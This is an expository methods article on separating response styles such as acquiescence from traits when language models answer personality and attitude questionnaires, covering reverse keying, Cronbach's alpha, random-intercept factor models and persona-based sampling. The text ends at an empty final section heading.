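# Separating Response Style from Trait in Language Models' Survey Answers

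## Response styles and why content and style are hard to tell apart

Psychologists measure personality, attitudes and appetite for risk largely by questionnaire, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. The respondent, whether a person, a model or a model playing a character, rates a list of statements on a numbered scale. Each rating depends partly on the statement's content and partly on the respondent's response style, which is a tendency to use the scale in a certain way regardless of content, such as agreeing with everything or keeping to the middle. Researchers in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, have worked on separating style from content in human answers for almost a century, and the same problem now arises in models' answers.

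Suppose a model rates two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and gives a 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Both statements measure neuroticism, the tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses the pair to explain how such scales work. Agreeing with the first statement suggests a fairly neurotic respondent, while agreeing with the second suggests a fairly calm one. A person could mean both answers, since many people who worry stay composed around others. But the model may just tend to answer 4 whatever the statement says, and two answers are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

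### How ratings become a score

"I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, meaning that agreement indicates more neuroticism. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates less. Before averaging, researchers recode the reverse-keyed answers by reflecting them about the midpoint, which on a five-point scale turns an answer *x* into 6 − *x*. The model's 4 on the second item becomes a 2, and its neuroticism score is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3. The score would have been 4 if the questionnaire had contained only the item about worrying, and 2 if it had contained only the item about keeping cool.

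Whether an item is reverse-keyed depends on how it is scored, not on whether it contains a negation. "I keep my cool" contains no "not", yet it runs against the trait. Solís Salazar gives three negative wordings of the idea that people are honest: people are "not honest", "dishonest" or "not dishonest". On a scale of belief in honesty, the first two would be reverse-keyed, while "not dishonest" would be forward-keyed despite its negations.

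The score stands in for a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the way answers vary together. If respondents who agree that they worry also tend to agree that they panic easily, and to disagree that they keep their cool, a single underlying trait could account for all three. (To speak of a model's "trait" in this sense is to name what the instrument aims at. The model may have nothing of the kind.)

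How closely the items of a scale hang together is its internal consistency, and the usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items whose recoded answers correlate with one another at *r̄* on average, Meyer and colleagues compute it as

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.81, which most researchers would consider good. Alpha reflects how strongly the answers correlate, whatever the cause.

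### Four styles and three lookalikes

*Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, lists eight styles, but most research concerns four. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with items regardless of content, and disacquiescence is a tendency to disagree with them. Both are directional biases, meaning a constant shift toward one end of the scale. An acquiescent respondent might answer 4 and 4 to the two neuroticism items, and a disacquiescent one might answer 2 and 2. Extreme responding is a preference for the end points. An extreme responder might answer 5 and 1 where someone of the same temperament without that preference would answer 4 and 2. Midpoint responding is a preference for the middle category, which produces answers of 3 and 3.

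Response styles also distort correlations between scales. If two scales are keyed in the same direction, people who agree with everything will score high on both, and the scales will correlate even when the traits do not. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a consumer survey in which health consciousness correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism, a pairing with no obvious rationale. Controlling for response styles reduced that correlation to 0.02. It also reduced the more plausible correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness, from 0.40 to 0.20.

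Social desirability is the habit of choosing the answer that looks good. Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, in *Response biases*, distinguish it from response styles because it requires the respondent to understand the item. Someone who wants to make a good impression will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. Meyer and colleagues point out that the distortion therefore ends up in the trait score, and reverse keying does not remove it.

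Carelessness can produce the same pattern of answers as acquiescence. In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert call respondents careless when they work out what a questionnaire is about and then answer from their general position, without noticing that an item is reversed. A worrier who has just agreed with five statements about worrying may also agree with "I keep my cool". Carelessness in this sense is a failure of comprehension, whereas Weijters and colleagues place acquiescence at the last stage of answering, when a respondent turns a finished judgment into a mark on the scale. Carelessness should therefore be worst when a reversed item follows a block of forward-keyed ones, while acquiescence should not depend on item order. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A New Model for Acquiescence*, describe a rival view on which people acquiesce earlier, by failing to reconsider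 a statement they have provisionally accepted.

Misresponse is answering a reversed or negated item as though its wording were positive. Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, looked for answers on the same side of neutral to both reversed and ordinary items, and found a rate of about 20% across four experiments and published data. Neither inattention nor acquiescence fitted the pattern of errors and response times. Swain and colleagues attributed the errors to the difficulty of verification, since comparing a belief with a reversed statement takes more mental steps and each step can go wrong. Misresponse may also occur in language models, which Meyer and colleagues note handle negation unreliably. If a model answers 4 to both an item and its reversal, the cause may be a misread sentence rather than a habit of agreeing.

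### From response sets to response styles

Much of the older vocabulary comes from the American psychologist Lee Cronbach. As Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* recounts, Cronbach in 1946 defined a response set as a habit or passing disposition that leads a person to answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. He had met the problem in true-false examinations, where students who are unsure tend to answer "true". Weak students therefore gain marks on the true items, and the false items better distinguish those who know the material. In 1950 he suggested that testers could address the problem by changing the form of the test, tightening the instructions, or scoring the response set itself and using that score as a correction.

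Cronbach treated response sets mainly as a source of error, though he allowed that some reflected personality. Others gave that possibility more weight. In 1958 Douglas Jackson and Messick proposed the name "response style" for the stable kind, and in 1960 Couch and Keniston's study of "yeasayers" and "naysayers" found that people who acquiesced tended to be extroverted, expressive and impulsive. In *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, Messick (1966) then divided acquiescence into a tendency to agree with items one doesn't know how to answer and a tendency to accept all sorts of characteristics as true of oneself. As Plieninger and Heck explain, negated items distinguish the two, because a respondent with the general habit of agreeing says yes to "happy", "sad" and "not happy", while one who readily accepts descriptions says yes to "happy" and "sad" but no to "not happy".

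Leonard Rorer called response styles a myth in 1965, and Bentler, Jackson and Messick replied to him in 1971. Plieninger and Heck report that researchers now broadly agree that both content and acquiescence affect answers, and that acquiescence has the smaller effect. That ranking is a finding about people and may not hold for language models.

Most authors now start from Delroy Paulhus's 1991 definition of response bias, quoted by Wetzel and colleagues, as a systematic tendency to answer questionnaire items "on some basis other than the specific item content". This definition also covers social desirability. Response styles are a narrower class of response bias, in which the respondent favours certain categories of the scale regardless of the item's content.

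### The identification problem

The F scale, a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, shows why it matters to separate style from content. In its original form, agreement with any item counted as authoritarian. Scores correlated with measures of ethnocentrism, misanthropy, rigidity, dogmatism and several other traits, which together seemed to describe a personality type. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, raised the possibility that a habit of agreeing contributed more to these correlations than the items' content did.

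A respondent might average 4 on a neuroticism scale whose items are all forward-keyed. If each answer is the respondent's trait level plus a shift that depends on the respondent but not on the item, many combinations of trait level and shift produce that average. The table lists four of them, along with the average each respondent would give on reverse-keyed items, where the answer before the shift is 6 minus the trait level.

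| Trait level | Constant shift | Average, forward-keyed items | Average, reverse-keyed items (not recoded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | +0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

Without the right-hand column, these respondents can't be told apart. More forward-keyed items would not help, because averaging removes random noise but not a constant shift. A high alpha would not help either, because when respondents differ in their shifts, their answers rise and fall together across items exactly as they would if the respondents differed in neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues state that the apparent reliability of a scale without full balance is compatible with a genuine trait, a pure response bias, or any mixture of the two.

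Reverse-keyed items resolve the ambiguity for directional bias. The model that answered 4 and 4 fits the bottom row, a middling trait with an upward shift of one point, provided it did not misread the items or answer carelessly. Reversal helps much less with the other styles. A respondent who answers 5 to "I worry about things" and 1 to "I keep my cool" may be very neurotic, or moderately neurotic with a tendency to choose end points, and the two answers are consistent either way. Wetzel and colleagues note that with a single trait and a single dimension of extreme responding, no statistical model can separate people who are high on the trait from people who are high on extreme responding. A row of 3s could likewise reflect an average trait or a tendency to choose the midpoint.

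### Two designs that break the tie

To separate acquiescence from a trait, researchers use items keyed in opposite directions and estimate a latent acquiescence factor alongside the trait. This factor shifts all of a respondent's raw answers by the same amount, whereas the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, so a scale with both kinds contains the information needed to estimate each. Weijters and Baumgartner report in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys* that reversed items can lower reliability and complicate the factor structure, but they still recommend using them with caution. Weijters and colleagues describe an example from self-esteem research, where regular and reversed items fit together so poorly that some researchers replaced the single trait with two, positive and negative self-esteem, although the split may reflect the items'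 wording more than the respondents themselves.

A style index counts or averages answer categories over many items on unrelated subjects. If a respondent strongly agrees with statements about gardening, taxation, punctuality and jazz, no single trait is likely to explain it, so the agreement is evidence of a response style. The same items can supply counts of end points and midpoints, so this design measures all four styles, while opposite keying addresses only direction. The drawback is length. Wetzel and colleagues cite a recommendation of 14 extra items per style indicator and doubt that human test-takers will often have the time or patience. This objection has less force for a language model, which will not get bored. The items must still be unrelated, because any content they share will be mistaken for style.

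Item response trees, the other main approach, require neither feature in their basic form. A tree splits one rating into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions: whether to take the middle category, whether to agree or disagree, and whether to go to the extreme. The analyst then assumes that the trait governs the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, while styles govern the rest. The tree separates trait from style only to the extent that this assumption holds. The basic tree also leaves acquiescence mixed in with the trait, so Plieninger and Heck added a branch for it. When Wetzel and colleagues surveyed the various methods, it was still an open question how far their results agreed, even for human data.

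Researchers already use these instruments to describe language models, although the question remains open. Meyer and colleagues cite work that presents models' personality profiles as reliable and valid, labels models risk-averse or risk-seeking based on decision tasks, and finds that they lean liberal on political questionnaires. Such scores matter for safety assessments and for deciding whether a model can stand in for human participants in research. Yet many of the instruments have few or no reverse-keyed items, and Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the differences between the 56 models they tested to directional bias. One scale they mention, DOSPERT, is a widely used questionnaire on risk taking with no reverse-keyed items. A model that scores high on it may favour risk or may favour high numbers, and its DOSPERT answers alone are not enough to tell which.

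## The acquiescence factor: agreement as a second latent variable

Analysts can use the same answers that measure the trait to estimate a respondent's directional bias as a separate latent variable, called the acquiescence factor.

### From a single answer to a factor model

Meyer and colleagues write the raw answer of respondent *i* to item *j*, before any recoding, as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

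The midpoint of the scale is *m*, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The respondent's trait level is θ, on the same scale as the answers. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The directional bias *b* is positive for respondents who lean toward high numbers and negative for those who lean toward low ones. The noise ε is anything else that affects this one answer. Because *k* multiplies the trait but not the bias, the expected answer is θ + *b* for a forward-keyed item and 2*m* − θ + *b* for a reverse-keyed one. On a five-point scale, a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 give an expected answer of 4 in both cases.

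Factor analysis describes an answer as an intercept, plus a loading times a latent variable, plus noise. The intercept is the item's baseline answer, and the loading is how far the answer moves when the latent variable rises by one unit. Multiplying out the equation above puts it in this form, with two latent variables:

$$x_{ij} = m(1-k_j) + k_j\,\theta_i + 1\cdot b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The trait loads +1 on forward-keyed items and −1 on reverse-keyed ones, while the bias loads +1 on every item. In practice, analysts estimate the intercepts and trait loadings from the data, because some statements are easier to agree with than others and some reflect the trait better. They keep the bias loadings at 1, so the bias acts like a part of the intercept that varies between respondents, which is why statisticians also call it a random intercept.

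Software fits the model to the covariances between items, which measure how much the answers to two items rise and fall together across respondents. If trait and bias are independent, two items with the same keying have a covariance of var(θ) + var(*b*), and two items with opposite keying have a covariance of var(*b*) − var(θ). An analyst who observes both can solve for the two variances. With only forward-keyed items, the analyst observes only the sum. De la Fuente and Abad (2020), in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, note that acquiescence and content should not be separable in that case.

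For questionnaires with several traits, Aichholzer (2015), in *Controlling acquiescence bias in measurement invariance tests*, gives the general form

$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Psi\Lambda^{\top} + \varphi\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} + \Theta.$$

Σ holds the model's predicted covariances, Λ the trait loadings, Ψ the variances and covariances of the traits, and Θ the noise variances. The middle term adds φ, the variance of the bias, to every entry of Σ. φ is the only parameter the acquiescence factor adds to the model. The analyst has to enter raw answers because recoding the reverse-keyed items would change their bias loadings to −1.

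### How the model took shape

The idea of an agreement factor with equal loadings goes back at least to Mirowsky and Ross (1991). In *Modeling Acquiescence in Measurement Models for Two Balanced Sets of Items*, Billiet and McClendon (2000) would call such a factor acquiescence only if it was common to at least two separate concepts, each measured with its own balanced set of items. A factor behind only one concept could be a quirk of those particular items.

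Their data came from a Belgian election survey. Six items concerned immigrants as a threat, such as "Guest workers endanger the employment of the Belgians" and, worded in the opposite direction, "The presence of different cultures enriches our society". Four more concerned distrust of politicians. Billiet (2012), in *Assessing cross-cultural measurement equivalence taking differences in response style into account*, reports that across Flemish and Walloon samples the style factor reduced chi-square, a measure of misfit, from 431 to 193 while adding only one parameter. Its effect on individual items was small, though. In the 1999 survey, the standardized loadings of the immigration items were 0.71 to 0.81 on content, ignoring sign, and 0.17 on style. Squaring a loading gives the share of the item's variance that the factor explains, which is 51 to 66% for content and about 3% for style.

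Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman arrived at the same mathematics in 2006 by questioning a different assumption. Ordinary factor analysis gives each item one intercept for everybody. Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman split that intercept into a fixed part that differs between items and a random part that differs between respondents, as Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*. De la Fuente and Abad point out that this is equivalent to adding a factor with equal loadings that is uncorrelated with the traits. This new starting point broadened the model's use, because a random intercept can represent any consistent difference in how people use the scale, and analysts could add one to a single questionnaire without a second concept. They have since used it on questionnaires that seem to measure two things but in theory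 should measure one. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, for example, applies this reasoning to a short scale on whether people feel in control of their lives, and cautions that the method makes sense only with reverse-coded items.

*Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias* (Savalei and Falk, 2014) compared the equal-loading factor with two other corrections and with no correction. One of the other corrections subtracts each respondent's own average from all their answers. The other extracts factors without fixing their loadings and then rotates them toward an expected pattern. The equal-loading factor performed best overall and held up when its assumptions were false. Making no correction also recovered the trait loadings surprisingly well as long as acquiescence was not very strong. This is reassuring for much human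 data, but not for the language models that Meyer and colleagues tested, where bias accounted for more of the differences than the trait did.

### Trait and bias from two averages

Nobody needs factor-analysis software to estimate the bias of a single respondent. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the respondent's average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are approximately

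$$\bar R_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar R_r = 2m - \theta + b.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac12(\bar R_f - \bar R_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac12(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m.$$

The trait estimate comes from half the difference and the bias estimate from half the sum. Suppose a respondent averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.0 on the reverse-keyed items of a five-point scale. Half the difference is 0.6, so the trait estimate is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. Half the sum is 3.6, so the bias estimate is 3.6 − 3 = +0.6. A questionnaire with only the forward-keyed items would have put this respondent at 4.2, and one with only the reverse-keyed items, after recoding, at 3.0. (If the scale has equal numbers of each, the ordinary recoded average is also 3.6, so balance alone already removes a constant shift from the score.)

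Both estimates have the same standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. With five items keyed in each direction and a noise variance of 0.40 per answer, the standard error is 0.2, so a bias of +0.6 is three standard errors from zero. With only one item keyed in each direction, the standard error would be about 0.45, so a pair of answers such as 4 and 4 is weak evidence about any one respondent.

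### How much of the variation is bias

The same two averages show whether a group of respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. Across respondents, the covariance of the averages is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; 2m - \theta + b) = \mathrm{var}(b) - \mathrm{var}(\theta).$$

If people differ mostly in neuroticism, those who score high on the worrying items will score low on the calm ones, and the covariance will be negative. If they differ mostly in how readily they choose high numbers, it will be positive. Each average has a variance of var(θ) + var(*b*) once there are enough items to ignore noise. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of stable differences that is due to bias:

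$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{var}(b) - \mathrm{var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{var}(b) + \mathrm{var}(\theta)}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{var}(b)}{\mathrm{var}(\theta) + \mathrm{var}(b)} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

In the sample of 20,993 people that Meyer and colleagues used for comparison, ρ for neuroticism was −0.82, which gives a bias share of 9%. Agreeableness had the weakest correlation of the five traits, −0.69, which gives a share of about 16%. For the 56 language models, the shares were 81 to 90%. Noise pulls ρ toward zero and the share toward one half, so with short scales the formula understates whichever source is larger.

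Respondents can be biased even when the bias share is low. If every respondent shifts every answer up by 0.6, var(*b*) and the bias share are both zero, yet every score on a forward-keyed questionnaire is 0.6 too high. The formula depends only on differences between respondents, so a bias common to all of them drops out. The random-intercept model has the same limit when analysts estimate the item intercepts freely, because a common shift raises all the item intercepts.

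### What keying does to alpha

Cronbach's alpha depends on the average correlation between recoded items. Recoding a reverse-keyed item turns its answer into 2*m* − *x*, which equals θ − *b* − ε. The trait then has the same sign as on the forward-keyed items, but the bias has the opposite sign. After recoding, the covariance between two items is therefore var(θ) + var(*b*) if they were originally keyed in the same direction and var(θ) − var(*b*) if they were not.

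Take ten items and a group of respondents whose answers have a trait variance of 0.02, a bias variance of 0.58 and a noise variance of 0.40. These add up to 1, so covariances and correlations are the same. If all ten items are forward-keyed, every pair correlates at 0.60, and alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{10 \times 0.60}{1 + 9 \times 0.60} \approx 0.94.$$

Most researchers would call this excellent, although almost none of it comes from the trait. If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, 20 of the 45 pairs still correlate at 0.60, but the other 25 correlate at −0.56. The average is about −0.044, and

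$$\alpha = \frac{10 \times (-0.044)}{1 + 9 \times (-0.044)} \approx -0.74.$$

A negative alpha can't be interpreted as a degree of reliability. Alpha is negative here because a balanced scale has more mixed pairs than matched ones, and the bias makes the scores in mixed pairs correlate negatively. Pure noise would give an alpha of about zero.

The table compares this group with one in which the trait variance is 0.54 and the bias variance is 0.06. Bias is then 10% of the two combined, which is within the range that Meyer and colleagues found in people. The noise variance is 0.40 in both groups.

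| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha when bias dominates | Alpha when the trait dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| 5 | −0.74 | 0.92 |

With no reverse-keyed items, the two groups have the same alpha. When two of the ten items are reverse-keyed, the bias-dominated group still has an alpha of 0.70, which many researchers would accept. A few reverse-keyed items therefore give little protection to someone who looks only at alpha, though the correlation between the forward and reverse averages would already be strongly positive.

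### Where the assumptions can fail

The derivations assume that the bias shifts every answer equally, that it is independent of the trait, that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements are equally easy to agree with, and that respondents read the reversals correctly. The consequences differ considerably depending on which assumption fails.

An equal shift is impossible for a respondent who is already at the end of the scale. In Nieto and colleagues' example, someone high on the trait would truthfully average 3.6 on the forward-keyed items and 1.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a four-point scale. Acquiescence changes only the disagreements, turning them into agreements, so the averages become 3.6 and 3.4. With a midpoint of 2.5, the formulas give a trait of 2.6 and a bias of +1.0. The bias is real, but the trait estimate is a full point below the true 3.6. Plieninger and Heck base their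 rival model on this kind of process, in which a respondent has some probability of entering a state that always ends in agreement and otherwise answers from content. They also observe that the random intercept treats acquiescence and disacquiescence as two ends of one dimension, which need not be true.

Simulations suggest that when acquiescence affects items moderately unequally, the model still estimates trait loadings well but estimates acquiescence loadings less accurately. De la Fuente and Abad generated data with two traits and an acquiescence factor, and in some conditions made acquiescence affect forward-keyed items more than reverse-keyed ones. When the standardized acquiescence loadings differed by 0.2, the typical error rose from 0.036 to 0.048 in the trait loadings and from 0.016 to 0.104 in the acquiescence loadings.

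A shift that affects every item equally can't be detected in any single item. Before comparing groups, researchers usually test whether each item works the same way in all of them. Aichholzer did this for educational groups in Germany and the United States, using two ten-item personality questionnaires, and found that controlling for acquiescence barely changed the results. He concluded that such tests are unsuitable for detecting differences in acquiescence.

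Analysts assume that trait and bias are independent partly for convenience. Suppose respondents with more of the trait also tend to acquiesce, so that *b* contains a part equal to 0.2 times the trait. The trait's loading then looks like 1.2 on forward-keyed items and −0.8 on reverse-keyed ones, as if the reversed items were weaker measures. Analysts who estimate the trait loadings freely can't distinguish these cases from the data, so they set the correlation between trait and bias to zero to identify the model. That assumption is probably wrong for some human traits. *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles*, a study of facets of the Big Five personality traits, found that acquiescence and disacquiescence were strongly related to several of them, while extreme and midpoint responding were mostly independent.

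The estimated bias share remains fairly accurate when trait and bias correlate. The covariance of the two averages is still var(*b*) − var(θ), because the extra terms cancel, so the sign of ρ still shows which variance is larger. The size of ρ does change, so if the true bias share is 10% and trait and bias correlate at 0.5, the formula gives about 8%.

Differences in item difficulty can distort the estimate of a single respondent's bias, but not comparisons between respondents. In the worked example, averages of 4.2 and 3.0 gave a bias of +0.6. An unbiased respondent would produce the same averages if both sets of statements were so mild that anyone would rate them 0.6 higher than the equation predicts. If only the forward-keyed statements were that mild, the error would add 0.3 to the trait estimate and 0.3 to the bias estimate. These errors are the same for every respondent, so they don't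 change covariances, bias shares or alpha. It's therefore safer to call one respondent more acquiescent than another on the same items than to call either of them acquiescent. Meyer and colleagues list item difficulty among the components their deliberately simple model omits.

Misreading reverse-keyed items distorts the estimates most. A respondent who treats every reverse-keyed item as forward-keyed will average θ on both sets. The half-difference is then zero, which puts the trait estimate at the midpoint, and the half-sum puts the trait's whole deviation from the midpoint into the bias estimate. In the example from Nieto and colleagues, neither careless respondent has any tendency to agree or disagree, but the one with a true trait of 3.6 appears to have a trait of 2.5 and a bias of +1.1, and the one with a true trait of 1.4 appears to have a trait of 2.5 and a bias of −1.1.

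This kind of carelessness can produce the same estimate as any bias share. Suppose a fraction *p* of respondents misread every reversal, the rest read them all correctly, nobody has a directional bias, and traits centre on the midpoint in both groups. The correlation between the two averages is then 2*p* − 1, and the formula returns a bias share of exactly *p*. The 9 to 16% in the human sample could therefore mean that everyone acquiesces a little, or that 9 to 16% of people misread the reversals. The second explanation is plausible, because Nieto and colleagues cite a simulation by Schmitt and Stults in which 10% of respondents answering carelessly was enough to produce a spurious second dimension.

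### A style or an effect of wording

Researchers who regard the factor as a personal style point first to its stability. Billiet and Davidov (2008), in *Testing the Stability of an Acquiescence Style Factor*, followed the same Belgian respondents from 1995 to 1999, and Billiet reports a correlation of 0.56 between the style factors in those two years. De la Fuente and Abad cite correlations of around 0.6 over intervals of both two months and four years. If acquiescence were a passing mood, the correlation should have been lower over the longer interval. De la Fuente and Abad also cite medium to high correlations between acquiescence factors from personality questionnaires and those from attitude questionnaires.

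In one of the Flemish samples, Billiet found that the style factor correlated at 0.90 with a simple count of agreements over 14 balanced items. A high correlation is expected, since the count and the factor draw on the same answers. He adds that respondents who simply pick the first option on the answer card would produce the same correlation. Another of his results is harder to explain by that habit or by careless reading. One item about immigrants in a 1995 survey asked for an answer between "decrease" and "increase" instead of agreement, and it did not load significantly on the style factor, so the factor seems to have been specific to agreeing.

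The link with education fits either view, because people with less schooling may agree more readily or may have more trouble with reversed statements. Billiet reports that the style factor correlated at −0.23 with education and 0.15 with age, in line with earlier findings that less educated and older people say yes more often. But Nieto and colleagues cite work by Marsh in which wording effects were weaker among verbally able students. Stability over four years doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since reading ability is about as stable as a response style would be.

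The strongest challenge to the idea that acquiescence is a fixed personal style comes from the Netherlands. For *Response style behavior*, Kieruj and Moors (2011) gave 6,843 members of an internet panel three balanced sets of four items, with scales of 5 to 11 points. Extreme responding appeared at every scale length, but evidence of acquiescence was weak, even though two of the sets came from the research in which Billiet and McClendon had found it. Billiet and McClendon's respondents had answered in long face-to-face interviews, where politeness or fatigue may encourage people to agree. The samples also differed in country and year, so the comparison can't show that the interviews caused the difference. Still, if acquiescence were a fixed personal style, it should have been easier to find in the Dutch panel.

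Good model fit does not show that a second factor is acquiescence. Nieto and colleagues simulated acquiescence, carelessness and difficulty in verifying statements, and the random-intercept model fitted the data excellently in all three cases, though its trait scores were no closer to the true values than those of a model without the extra factor. Billiet describes a similar case with real European survey items on the welfare state, where adding a style factor improved the fit and the factor correlated rather strongly with the number of agreements. He nevertheless decided that it was not acquiescence, because most of the concepts had items worded in only one direction. In the Walloon sample, the factor correlated at −0.21 with the belief that welfare makes people lazy, which suggests that it partly reflected the content of the items.

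Billiet and McClendon's requirement of two concepts is a better test than model fit. A careless reader who is high on one trait and low on the other will seem to favor agreement on the first set of items and disagreement on the second, whereas a true acquiescer will favor agreement on both. The test works best when the traits are unrelated. In the Belgian data, perceived ethnic threat and political distrust correlated at about 0.50, so a careless respondent would often have leaned the same way on both sets too. This makes the common factor weaker evidence of a response style.

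Experimenters can rule out some alternative explanations directly when they test language models. Meyer and colleagues gave the model each item in a fresh conversation, so no earlier item could create an expectation that made it overlook a reversal. Their correlations also changed very little, by −0.03 to +0.08, when they removed the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. A model could still misread a reversed statement that has no "not" by responding to its general subject and missing its direction.

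## Who the respondents are when language models answer

A factor loading or a bias share describes how respondents differ from one another, so estimating either takes more than one answer sheet. Psychologists get more by recruiting more people. Researchers who study language models can give a questionnaire to many models, have one model answer as many different characters, or ask one model the same questions repeatedly. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether a model is an individual or a population, and note that earlier studies had treated it as one or the other. The choice between the two determines what "trait" and "style" refer to.

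### Three ways to get a sample

Meyer and colleagues treat each of their 56 models as one respondent. They assign no character and set the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most probable output. Trait and style variance in this panel are therefore both differences between trained systems. Trait variance means that some models' default answers describe a more neurotic respondent than others' do, and style variance means that some models tend to choose high numbers and others low ones.

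A persona is a short description that the model receives along with the question. Sühr and colleagues used 100 of them, including a vegan with a marketing job who meditates and does yoga. With personas, trait variance is how much one model's answers change when the description changes. Style variance is how much its lean changes with the description, for example if it makes less educated characters agree more. The model's own lean shifts the answers of all its characters equally, so it adds to neither variance. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found such a shift, specific to each model, when two models played 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey. An acquiescence factor in persona data therefore shows which characters the model portrays as agreeing readily, and a model that agrees with everything, whoever it plays, would not produce one.

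Repeated draws come from running one model many times at a temperature above zero, so that its answers vary randomly. Trait variance would then mean that the model is more neurotic on some runs than on others. But if each item is asked in a fresh conversation, the answers within a run are independent, and the run number is only a label the researcher assigned. The expected covariance between items is zero, so any factor that turns up is due to chance. If the whole questionnaire is given in one conversation, runs can differ consistently, though perhaps only because early answers influence later ones.

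A small example shows how the samples can give conflicting results. Suppose model A shifts every answer up by one point and model B shifts every answer down by one. Both have a default trait level of 3, and apart from these shifts, both faithfully portray a worrier (trait level 4) and a calm person (trait level 2).

| Answer sheet | Average, forward-keyed items | Average, reverse-keyed items (not recoded) |
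|---|---|---|
| Model A, no persona | 4 | 4 |
| Model B, no persona | 2 | 2 |
| Model A as worrier | 5 | 3 |
| Model A as calm person | 3 | 5 |
| Model B as worrier | 3 | 1 |
| Model B as calm person | 1 | 3 |

The forward and reverse averages rise together across the two models without personas, so the bias share is 100%. They move in opposite directions across model A's two characters, so the share is 0%. Pooling the four persona sheets gives a correlation of zero and a share of 50%, and each of the three shares is correct for its own sample.

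Psychologists face a version of this problem when they compare differences between people with changes within one person. Borsboom and Haslbeck's *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* cites Molenaar's 2004 result that findings from one kind of analysis rarely apply to the other without unrealistic assumptions.

### Too little variance, or too orderly

When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire without personas, most items had no variance at temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. Items that always get the same answer can't be correlated with other items, so factor analysis was impossible. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports similar stability for a system called JEV. Its intraclass correlation over 30 calls was 0.997, meaning that almost all the variance was between different cases rather than between repeats of the same case. The study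 therefore uses its 12 matched personas, rather than the calls, as units of replication.

Other models' answers are less repeatable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models three items twice in identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. Such repeats show how noisy a model's answers are but don't add respondents. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) warns that analysing 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants makes confidence intervals far too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, instead of raw outputs.

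Giving a model different personas makes its answers vary a lot, but more predictably than people's answers do. Suchecki and Florès built each persona from one real respondent's attributes and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The attributes explained 19% of the variance in people's answers. In the models' answers, they explained variance equal to 62% of the total human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Running the same persona again added variance equal to only 12% of what the attributes left unexplained in people. The models' answers also varied along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people.

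Factor analysis of such data will probably find fewer and stronger factors than in people, and those factors partly describe the model's rule for turning a description into answers. Suchecki and Florès found that the rule relied heavily on a few attributes, above all the character's personal values. Adding personas would not broaden the conclusion. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that characters simulated on one model are not independent, so results generalize only to that model and to similar prompts.

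Variance shares also depend on how different the personas are. In *Stable Personas* (2026), where characters expressed a characteristic at different intensities, the choice of model accounted for 0.3% of the variance in self-reported scores. Yet the average score of the moderate characters ranged from 15.7 with Claude to 22.1 with GPT OSS. The model's share was probably so small because the characters themselves differed so much.

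### Few models, many of them related

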